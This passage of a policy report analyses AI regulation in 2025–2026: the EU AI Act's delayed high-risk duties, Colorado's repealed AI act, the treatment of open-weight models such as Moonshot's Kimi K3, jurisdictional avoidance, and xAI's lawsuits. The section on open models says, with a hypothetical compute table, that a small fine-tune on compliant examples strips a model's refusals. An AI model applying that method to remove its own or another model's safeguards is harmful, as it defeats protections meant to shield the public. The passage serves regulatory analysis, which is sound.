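On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), high-risk duties would start only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids, such as guidelines, were available. Companies would then have six more months for stand-alone systems and twelve for systems built into regulated products. Even if the standards were not ready, the duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for built-in ones.

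Under this design, companies would have benefited from late standards. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun on 1 September. A two-month delay in the standards would have postponed those duties by two months. Delays beyond 2 June 2027 would have brought no further benefit, because the duties would have begun on the final date regardless.

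The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council both preferred fixed dates. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted the Commission's latest possible dates as the fixed dates. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Its recitals list late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

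| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Current start | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines a year later | Unchanged | Until 2 August 2027 |
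| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Until 2 December 2026 |

For some products, the effect will last much longer than sixteen months. A high-risk system on the market before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a compliance deadline, 2 August 2030.

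The original Act already contained this exemption, but the delay lets more products qualify for it. Companies that rarely change their products will probably benefit most, because frequent updates make a significant change more likely.

### Who asked for what?

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises what the main groups wanted. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the same fixed deadlines that became law. Telecoms companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. SME United, which represents smaller businesses, wanted to tie the start to standards and official guidance. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay, and civil society groups and trade unions had opposed reopening the Act at all.

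The match between CCIA's request and the final law is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest possible ones. Parliament also publicly said it wanted fixed dates to give companies legal certainty. CCIA did less well on the duty to mark AI-generated content. The Commission proposed six extra months for systems already on the market, CCIA asked for twelve, and lawmakers allowed four.

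The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. The second claim is hard to accept, since lawmakers soon had to choose between a fixed start date and one tied to the standards. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the later timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. An impact assessment could have compared that saving with the harm to people whom the rules would have protected sooner.

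### Why did general-purpose models keep their dates?

The standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the EU relied on the Code of Practice, which was late too. The AI Act required the Code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Only a few days before they began, the AI Office published its guidelines on which models the duties cover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The Code also gives companies less protection than a harmonised standard, because following the Code creates no presumption of conformity.

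The duties still began on time, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. This weakens the argument that a duty cannot start without a harmonised standard. But the comparison is imperfect, because the high-risk rules also apply to many small businesses, which may struggle more than a large AI developer to work out what a vague requirement means.

A model released on 1 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while one released two days later had to comply immediately. A developer might try to claim the later deadline for a new model by presenting it as an update of an old one. The Commission's guidelines could support that claim, since they treat later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. This is only a prediction. The later deadline also matters less as developers replace their older models.

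The Commission first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information, which are not findings that a company broke the law. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One, about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring, went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies but had not named the companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

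Without the companies' names and their models' release dates, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 30 or so missing summaries are overdue. Some companies may have ignored the duty while nobody could enforce it, but others may offer only older models, whose summaries are not due until August 2027.

Some campaigners worry that the Commission will be too slow to use its powers. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

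### Colorado's law never took effect

Colorado postponed its AI Act and later repealed it. The act, signed in May 2024, covered high-risk systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people. Like the EU's high-risk rules, it regulated uses of AI rather than frontier models. It was due to start in February 2026, but the state delayed it until 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

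On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 act before it took effect (Morrison Foerster (2026)). The new law requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It drops the old law's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

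Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Enforcement may start later. In mid-2026, the legal news site LawFuel reported that enforcement depended on rules the attorney general had yet to write, and that a court stay was in place.

Critics of the original act objected to its broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back (2026)). Clearer rules could have reduced the uncertainty, and the new law requires the rulemaking that the old one left optional. But lawmakers also removed whole duties, which suggests they wanted to reduce the burden as well as the ambiguity. They did so openly and, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, with broad bipartisan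 support. Without the postponement from February to June, the original duties would have applied for about three months before the repeal.

### Could companies not comply, or did they gain from the delay?

The case for delay is that companies cannot sensibly prepare for duties nobody has defined. A business might spend heavily on one method of testing and then find that the standard requires another. The standards bodies also give ordinary reasons for being late. They say they were writing the first standards of their kind, needed consensus among very different groups, and had many experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

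The Commission also missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that companies deserved "the same breathing room", according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. The group had a point, since it is unfair to hold companies to a timetable that the regulator cannot keep.

Companies did lack clear instructions, but postponing the duties was not the only possible remedy. The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Kroet that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late. However, the recitals of the final Omnibus list common specifications among the things that were delayed.

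No public evidence shows that the companies helping to write the standards deliberately slowed a draft, though they had the means to do so. They have seats on JTC 21, which works by consensus, so any determined member can slow it down. But for most of the period they had little motive. Until November 2025, the law had a fixed start date, so late standards would have left companies with the duties but without the presumption of conformity. Delay would have helped them only if they expected the EU to postpone that date.

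Companies that had nothing to do with the late drafts may also have cited them to ask for more time than they needed.

The committee's records would help to distinguish these explanations. They could show who made the 400 requests about risk management, whether those people's employers were also lobbying for delay, and whether the requests improved the draft. The committee's work is confidential, so outsiders cannot check. The clearest evidence against a particular company would be an internal instruction to slow a draft down.

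A company whose only problem was missing standards should have been content for the duties to start soon after the standards arrived. SME United's position is consistent with this. CCIA wanted dates that would hold even if the standards were ready early, which fits a wish for delay somewhat better, although fixed dates are also easier to plan for.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect. If the remaining standards move at a similar pace, several could be in place before the duties on stand-alone systems start in December 2027. A company that still asked for a postponement then could no longer cite missing standards as the reason.

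## Do open-weight releases fall outside the rules?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, mostly fall within the rules. The EU exempts some of their providers from part of the paperwork, but not if the model is among the most capable. The three US state laws define a frontier model by its compute, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The larger gap appears after release, when the developer no longer controls the copies and most people who alter them have no duties under these laws.

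### What the EU exempts

A provider that qualifies for the exemption does not have to meet the Act's documentation duties or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the duties on copyright and training-data summaries still apply because published weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

To qualify for the exemption, the provider must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and it must not charge for any of this. Systemic-risk models never qualify, so the exemption matters mainly for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

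### When is a licence open?

Yew and colleagues pointed out in June 2025 that the AI Act did not define a free and open-source licence. They warned of "open-washing", in which a company presents a model as open but, for example, withholds documentation or restricts how others can use it.

The Commission's guidelines filled much of that gap a month later. They exclude licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, require another licence above a certain number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A provider also fails the test if it offers the model only on its own website and earns money there from fees or advertising.

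Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows that a model can be promoted as open-source and still carry a restrictive licence. Moonshot promised to release the weights under an open-source licence but published them in July 2026 under its own licence, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The Beijing Municipal Government had already called K3 the world's largest open-source language model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

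Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* includes the full licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model. But a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3".

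The agreement clause almost certainly disqualifies the licence in the EU, since it requires a separate commercial licence for a specific use. The display clause is easier to defend because the guidelines allow a licence to require credit for the author. The previous model, Kimi K2, had only the display clause (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so Moonshot had a reasonable case for calling K2 open source. Its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps both clauses, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

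Calling such a model open source is misleading but does not by itself breach the AI Act. A provider would breach the Act if it relied on the label to withhold documents the Act requires. There is no sign that Moonshot has done this, and it accurately describes K3.1 Pro as "open-weight".

The guidelines still leave developers some room to exploit them. They let a licence forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, and a developer could word such a clause broadly enough to keep competitors away. The Commission tries to prevent this by requiring the restriction to be proportionate and non-discriminatory. The guidelines also let a developer sell a premium version with advanced features alongside the free one. The free version could then be much weaker, although the public could still use and study it.

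### Who owes what for Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. Under the guidelines, the provider is the company that developed the model, not the site that stores the files, so any provider duties fall on Moonshot.

Moonshot's duties depend on whether K3.1 Pro is a systemic-risk model. Metro Libre reports that the model has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, the figure that The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* gives for K2, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^13), or 9.7 × 10^24 operations. That is just under the EU threshold of 10^25. But K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of K3 that Moonshot made with much more computation after the initial training,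 according to The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the total is probably above the threshold.

Even below that figure, K3.1 Pro's capabilities could put it in the systemic-risk category. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. After advertising these results, Moonshot would struggle to persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most capable.

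Moonshot's best counterargument would be that K3 was weak at hacking. British and American government institutes tested the model before its weights were released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 was far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But that result covers the older model and only one kind of risk.

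Moonshot therefore very probably has all the EU obligations of a closed developer, including documentation, an EU representative, notification, risk assessment and incident reports. A more open licence would not change this.

Under the US state laws, K3.1 Pro probably creates no duties. To reach 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as for K2, or an enormous amount of reinforcement learning. Revenue would not keep Moonshot out of the stricter tier for long. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), so its actual revenue for 2026 could exceed the states' $500 million limit. K3.1 Pro falls outside these rules because of the compute threshold, and a closed model of the same size would too.

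| Who | Likely duties in the EU | Likely duties in California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | All duties for a systemic-risk model | None, unless total training exceeds 10^26 |
| Hugging Face, which stores the files | None as a provider of the model | None |
| A company that builds a product on the unchanged model | Only those for its own AI system | None |
| A company that retrains it with more than a third of the original compute | Those of a systemic-risk provider, with documentation limited to its changes | None, unless total training exceeds 10^26 |

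### Open models above the state threshold

The state laws would apply to a developer that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Publishing weights makes the model available to third parties, so in California the developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release (DLA Piper, 2025).

Publishing a model's weights would leave some of the duties with little to apply to. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a large developer's safety framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights, and that task ends when the developer publishes them. The incident category for weights covers only "unauthorized" access or modification, in the wording Goodwin quotes, and an open licence authorises everyone. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that its model caused, but it might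 never learn of the model's role, because strangers would be running the model on their own computers.

New York uses California's definitions, and Illinois covers the same developers. From 2028, the Illinois auditor could check whether a developer followed its own framework before publishing a model, but not what happened to copies of the model afterward.

It is unsettled whether companies that modify open models must count the original developer's compute towards their own total. If they must, the law may cover companies such as Airbnb. If they don't have to, Curl warns, application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could offer models near the frontier without being covered. Curl suggests that California count all the compute but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb, but officials would have to decide what "substantial"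 means.

### Who is responsible after release?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can suspend a user, repair a weakness or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to other people's copies. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute says that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but recalling an open model would involve little more than taking down the download page.

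Anyone with a copy of the model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training on examples in which the model complies can undo much of that.

In the EU, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its original training took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^24, operations. A modifier would reach a third of that, 10^24 operations, by training K2 on about 5.2 trillion more tokens. The changes in this table are hypothetical.

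| Change to Kimi K2 | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original | New provider by this indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train it to stop refusing | 10 million | 1.9 × 10^18 | 0.00006% | No |
| Adapt it to legal work | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.6% | No |
| Retrain it heavily | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 39% | Yes |

If modifiers can neither learn nor estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. For K2, this would lower the limit from about 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, so a company has good reason to estimate the original compute.

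The Commission had sensible grounds for a high limit. Many European businesses adapt existing models, and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports a Commission spokesperson saying that small modifications should not bring all the burdens of the Act. But compute is a poor guide to danger here, because the change in the table that needs the least compute is the one that removes the safeguards. The modifier could argue that such a change leaves the model's abilities almost untouched. The guidelines call the one-third figure only indicative, so the Commission could reply that the change still alters the risk.

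The original provider may have to address part of this problem before release. The Commission justifies its limit on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. On that reading, Moonshot must consider before release what K3.1 Pro could do once someone had removed its refusals. For an open model below the systemic-risk category, however, the Act's rules for models do not require either the provider or a small-scale modifier to assess that risk.

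Some companies may already be far above the one-third limit. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that Cursor's Lee Robinson disclosed a compute split of one quarter to three quarters. If the quarter is the base model's share, Cursor used three times the original compute, which is nine times the limit. On the agency's figures for K2.5, which match those for K2, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. These numbers are rough and second-hand.

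### Does releasing weights mean neglecting safety?

Moonshot's handling of K3.1 Pro suggests that open-weight releases need not fall outside the rules. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

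Leaving skills out of an open model works better than teaching it to refuse, because anyone who wants them back has to find suitable data and train the model on it, which is harder than undoing a refusal. But K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard allows more capable releases as other developers' models advance the frontier.

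The measure may not have been purely voluntary. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws. Moonshot must have filtered its training data before the proposal, but it may have known what the government was planning. If K3.1 Pro is a systemic-risk model, the AI Act also required Moonshot to reduce such risks.

Moonshot also waited 12 days between offering the model through its service and publishing the weights. Outsiders can use such an interval to test a model while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights, as the British and American institutes did with K3.

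### Do developers open weights to escape the rules?

There is little evidence that companies publish model weights to gain the EU's open-source exemption, and Moonshot's record suggests that it did not. It released K2 on 11 July 2025, about three weeks before the EU's duties began. A year later, less than a week before EU fines could begin, it published K3 under a more restrictive licence. A company seeking the exemption would have made its licence more open. Moonshot may have realised that K3 was too capable to qualify anyway, but in that case the exemption cannot have been its reason for publishing K3's weights.

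The exemption is also worth little compared with what a developer gives away. The developer avoids some documentation and the cost of a representative, but competitors get a model that may have cost many millions to train.

Commercial and political motives explain open releases better. Gartner's Arun Chandrasekaran said in TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* that open licensing and low prices could attract developers and business customers around the world to Moonshot. Reuters, as summarised in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Китайська Moonshot AI оновила відкрито-ресурсну модель, конкуруючи з DeepSeek*, said that open releases display a company's technology and may help China withstand US restrictions. K3's licence lets companies use the model internally for free, but Moonshot probably gets a share of the revenue when others sell access to it. Interconnected's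 *Kimi's Tightrope* links these terms to the cost of training and to Moonshot's plans to go public.

These motives can be harmful. Yew and colleagues describe how a large company might give models away to make rivals' products worthless, or to get free labour from outside developers who improve its technology. The exemption would then benefit a company that was reducing competition, contrary to one of the Act's aims. But harm to competition is a separate problem from companies escaping safety rules, and the company would probably do the same without the exemption.

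It would be more reasonable to suspect a developer of exploiting the rules if it kept a model's training compute just under 10^25 FLOP, switched to a qualifying licence shortly before a duty began, and published nothing useful beyond the required files.

### The case for the exemption

EU lawmakers created the exemption on purpose. The guidelines quote the Act's recitals as saying that open models can contribute to research and innovation and bring growth to the European economy. A small company or university laboratory can build on such a model without paying for one or training its own. A provider that meets the conditions and uses the exemption for these purposes is complying with the Act as lawmakers intended.

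Openness can also replace some of the paperwork, because anyone with enough computing power can test an open model directly. With a closed model, a regulator has to trust much of what the developer submits. Moonshot released K3 with a 47-page technical report on the model's training methods and the equipment needed to run it. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

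The argument is weaker for models that few people can run. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, more than 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. A university without such equipment would have to rent it or pay a hosting company, and K3's licence requires the larger hosting companies to get Moonshot's agreement first.

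## Can a developer escape a rule by choosing where it operates?

A developer can rarely escape a jurisdiction's rule by moving its operations elsewhere if it still wants customers in that jurisdiction. Whether the frontier laws apply depends mostly on where people can use a model, so moving a headquarters or a data centre changes little. A developer can escape by giving up the market, and some have withheld products or threatened to leave. Location matters more for a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because there is no sale to bring the model under a particular jurisdiction's law.

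### What connects a developer to each law

Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models depend on whether the provider places the model on the EU market. The same article has a clause on output "used in the Union", which covers AI systems but does not mention models.

*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the matching recital is narrower than the article, because it refers only to output "intended to be used" in the EU. Suppose an American firm ranks job applicants for an American client, which forwards the ranking to its Paris office without telling the firm. The Paris office uses the ranking, so the article applies, but the firm never intended that use. The article should prevail over the recital, but the firm could argue in good faith that the Act does not cover it.

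New York's territorial limit applies to its whole act. The Illinois General Assembly used nearly the same words, but only in the section on ownership statements. California's SB 53 has no such language, as DLA Piper (2025) noted. Its literal text covers anyone in the world who has trained a frontier model.

A California court can hear a case only against a company with sufficient ties to the state, such as deliberate sales to its residents. A company could also invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden business elsewhere.

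### A developer in Singapore

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $2 billion in yearly revenue. In January 2027 it sells online access to customers worldwide but has no office or servers in Europe or the United States. All four laws probably apply to the company.

| Law | Connection | Maximum penalty if the company ignores the law |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sells access to customers in the EU | 3% of turnover, or $60 million |
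| California SB 53 | Sells to Californians | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Model deployed partly in New York | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model deployed partly in Illinois | As in New York, plus $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement |

The EU duties begin before the first sale. According to the European Commission (2025), a provider should estimate its training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers the model there. The Commission could fine a provider for failing to notify it and designate the model as a systemic-risk model.

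Collecting the fine would be harder. Courts generally do not enforce another country's public penalties, so the authorities would have to find money or business partners in their own jurisdiction. In 2024, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview called the decision unenforceable because it had no office or customers in the EU.

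Blocking access can work better than a fine. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Both cases concerned data protection, but the AI Act also lets the Commission order a model off the market.

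### Withholding a product

A developer can avoid the EU's duties for AI models by keeping its model out of the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If it did, the Commission's guidelines treat the company that brings the model in as its provider. That company may know little about how the developer trained the model.

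Meta has used a licence to exclude the EU. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, granted people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to those models. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models.

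This looks more like caution and bargaining than avoision. The AI Act's duties for such models were almost a year away, and Axios reported that Meta's real concern was whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Meta was also campaigning for clearer and lighter rules, and withholding the product helped its case. In 2025 it began training on Europeans' public posts after talks with the Irish regulator, but it kept the exclusion in the Llama 4 licence.

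The exception for finished products could become avoision if Meta earned money from European users through products that other companies sold, because Meta would keep some of the benefit of the market while those companies took on the duties. There is no evidence that Meta designed it for this purpose. Without the exception, an American company that used Llama in its app would have had to block European customers.

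A model can also be missing from a market for reasons unrelated to regulation there. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the US think tank CSIS. Europeans who could not use Mythos that summer lacked access because of Anthropic's caution or US law.

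### Threatening to leave

In May 2023, the European Parliament was considering duties for models like those behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Within days he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final AI Act kept duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed and later signed the Code of Practice.

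Altman's warning about leaving the EU was bargaining. He may have been sincere about the technical difficulty, since the draft was still changing and nobody knew what it would require. But a company that expected to leave would have had little reason to withdraw the warning so quickly, and the EU was too large a market to abandon lightly. A smaller country would have more to fear from such a threat. The UK, for example, lacks the EU's power to shape markets, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

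A year later, during the fight over California's SB 1047, OpenAI warned the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving elsewhere.

His reply was correct about legal duties but did not fully answer OpenAI. A founder might still leave because the state seemed hostile, and California would lose jobs and tax revenue even if its law still applied to the company. The governor vetoed SB 1047 that September, but his stated reasons were about how the bill determined which models it covered. California passed SB 53 the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

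### Moving training, computers or companies

In a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, Google argued that the law did not apply because the conduct took place in the cloud and on remote servers. According to Yew and colleagues, the court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. There is no sign that Google had moved any servers to escape the law, and a developer has little reason to try this if courts look at where the affected people live.

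A developer has a better chance of escaping copyright rules this way. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues call it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer could therefore copy European books on servers in a country with looser rules and sell the finished model in Europe. According to a recital in the Act, the duty to have a policy applies wherever the training happened. That would help the Commission against the developer, but it may not help an author who sues over the copying itself.

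Remote use of chips is the clearest documented case of moving computation to avoid a rule, although the rule concerned exports rather than AI safety. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those controls applied to shipping the chips, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and they planned to take the trained model home.

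If the rental was lawful, it fits the three conditions for avoision well. The chips never entered China, the company gained computing power, and the controls were meant to limit China's ability to train advanced AI. The purpose of the controls is less clear, though, because Washington also wanted American companies to keep selling chips abroad. In May 2025, the US government scrapped a planned rule that would have capped chip sales to many countries, including Malaysia. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers saw a gap in the existing rules.

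Moving a corporate entity achieves even less under the frontier laws. A foreign subsidiary that sells its model in the EU is still a provider, and the three states add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

A developer with offices in Texas and New York could, however, bar its New York staff from using an unreleased internal model and then argue that the model was not "operating" in New York. The company would still have to meet New York's requirements for any model it sold there, but it could leave this one out of its internal risk summaries. This is a prediction. The same tactic would be riskier in California, where the wording is broader.

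### Why companies often follow the strictest rule

Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer wants to sell the same one everywhere. If one large market requires a safety test, the developer only has to run it once and can use the results in every other market. Building a second, untested version for the rest of the world would usually cost more than it saved. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when EU rules shape products sold elsewhere in this way.

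Developers have less incentive to apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere when they can perform a duty separately in each place. For example, a developer can report an incident to the European Commission without reporting it in countries that don't require it.

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why American and European rules on frontier models are similar. It notes that the same companies, academics and campaigners helped shape both, and that the first influential document was an American executive order from 2023. Still, some American lawmakers have tried to borrow European rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from the one that became law, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer could have met the bill's publication requirements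 by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules.

American states have mostly copied one another. Governor Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then adopted California's revenue test to create what the law firm Jones Walker calls "a unified benchmark".

When states copy each other's AI laws, standards can fall as well as rise. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards SB 53 once it existed. New York's original bill required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from releasing models that posed too much risk, but all three provisions were dropped before the law reached its current form. Illinois raised the standard by adding an audit requirement to the shared template.

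### Do the three state laws conflict?

Developers argue that every state law adds lawyers, forms and deadlines, and that fifty different laws would be unworkable. This is the main argument for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. California and Illinois have accepted the same logic within their own borders by barring cities from making their own rules for frontier developers.

The three frontier laws, however, differ mostly in how the states administer them.

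| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Share of the agency's costs | None | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The act's duties, if the federal rules also require audits |

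Some differences between the states' rules are smaller than they seem. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires monthly updates to whistleblowers, as Illinois does, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists these updates among the ways Illinois goes beyond California.

None of the three laws forbids what another requires, so a developer can satisfy them all by following the strictest version of each duty. Suppose it learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a critical safety incident has occurred. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, but has until the Tuesday two weeks later to report to California. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, so the developer could send them the same text by the Thursday deadline. The Illinois audit adds a cost, but it would cost about as much if Illinois were the only state with a law.

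The complaint is more convincing about future laws. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and a pending one in Michigan would cover companies based on their computing spending rather than their revenue. Three attorneys general could also interpret the same phrase, such as "substantially modified", differently. New York's office can write further rules that the other states need not adopt.

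Complaints about unclear or conflicting rules have influenced the law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments that followed removed most of the conflict with California's law, along with some of New York's stricter duties.

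## What do lawsuits against AI laws achieve?

A lawsuit can delay an AI law, narrow it or push legislators to rewrite it, even if no court strikes it down. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws. Judges in California and Minnesota refused to block the laws, but before any judge had considered xAI's arguments in Colorado, the state's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement.

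California's AB 2013 concerns training data, Colorado's law concerned automated decisions about people, and Minnesota's bans AI tools that create fake nude images, so none of these is a frontier safety law. But xAI's arguments in the California and Colorado cases, about compelled speech, vague wording and the reach of state power, could also be used against SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

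### How a suit can delay a law without winning

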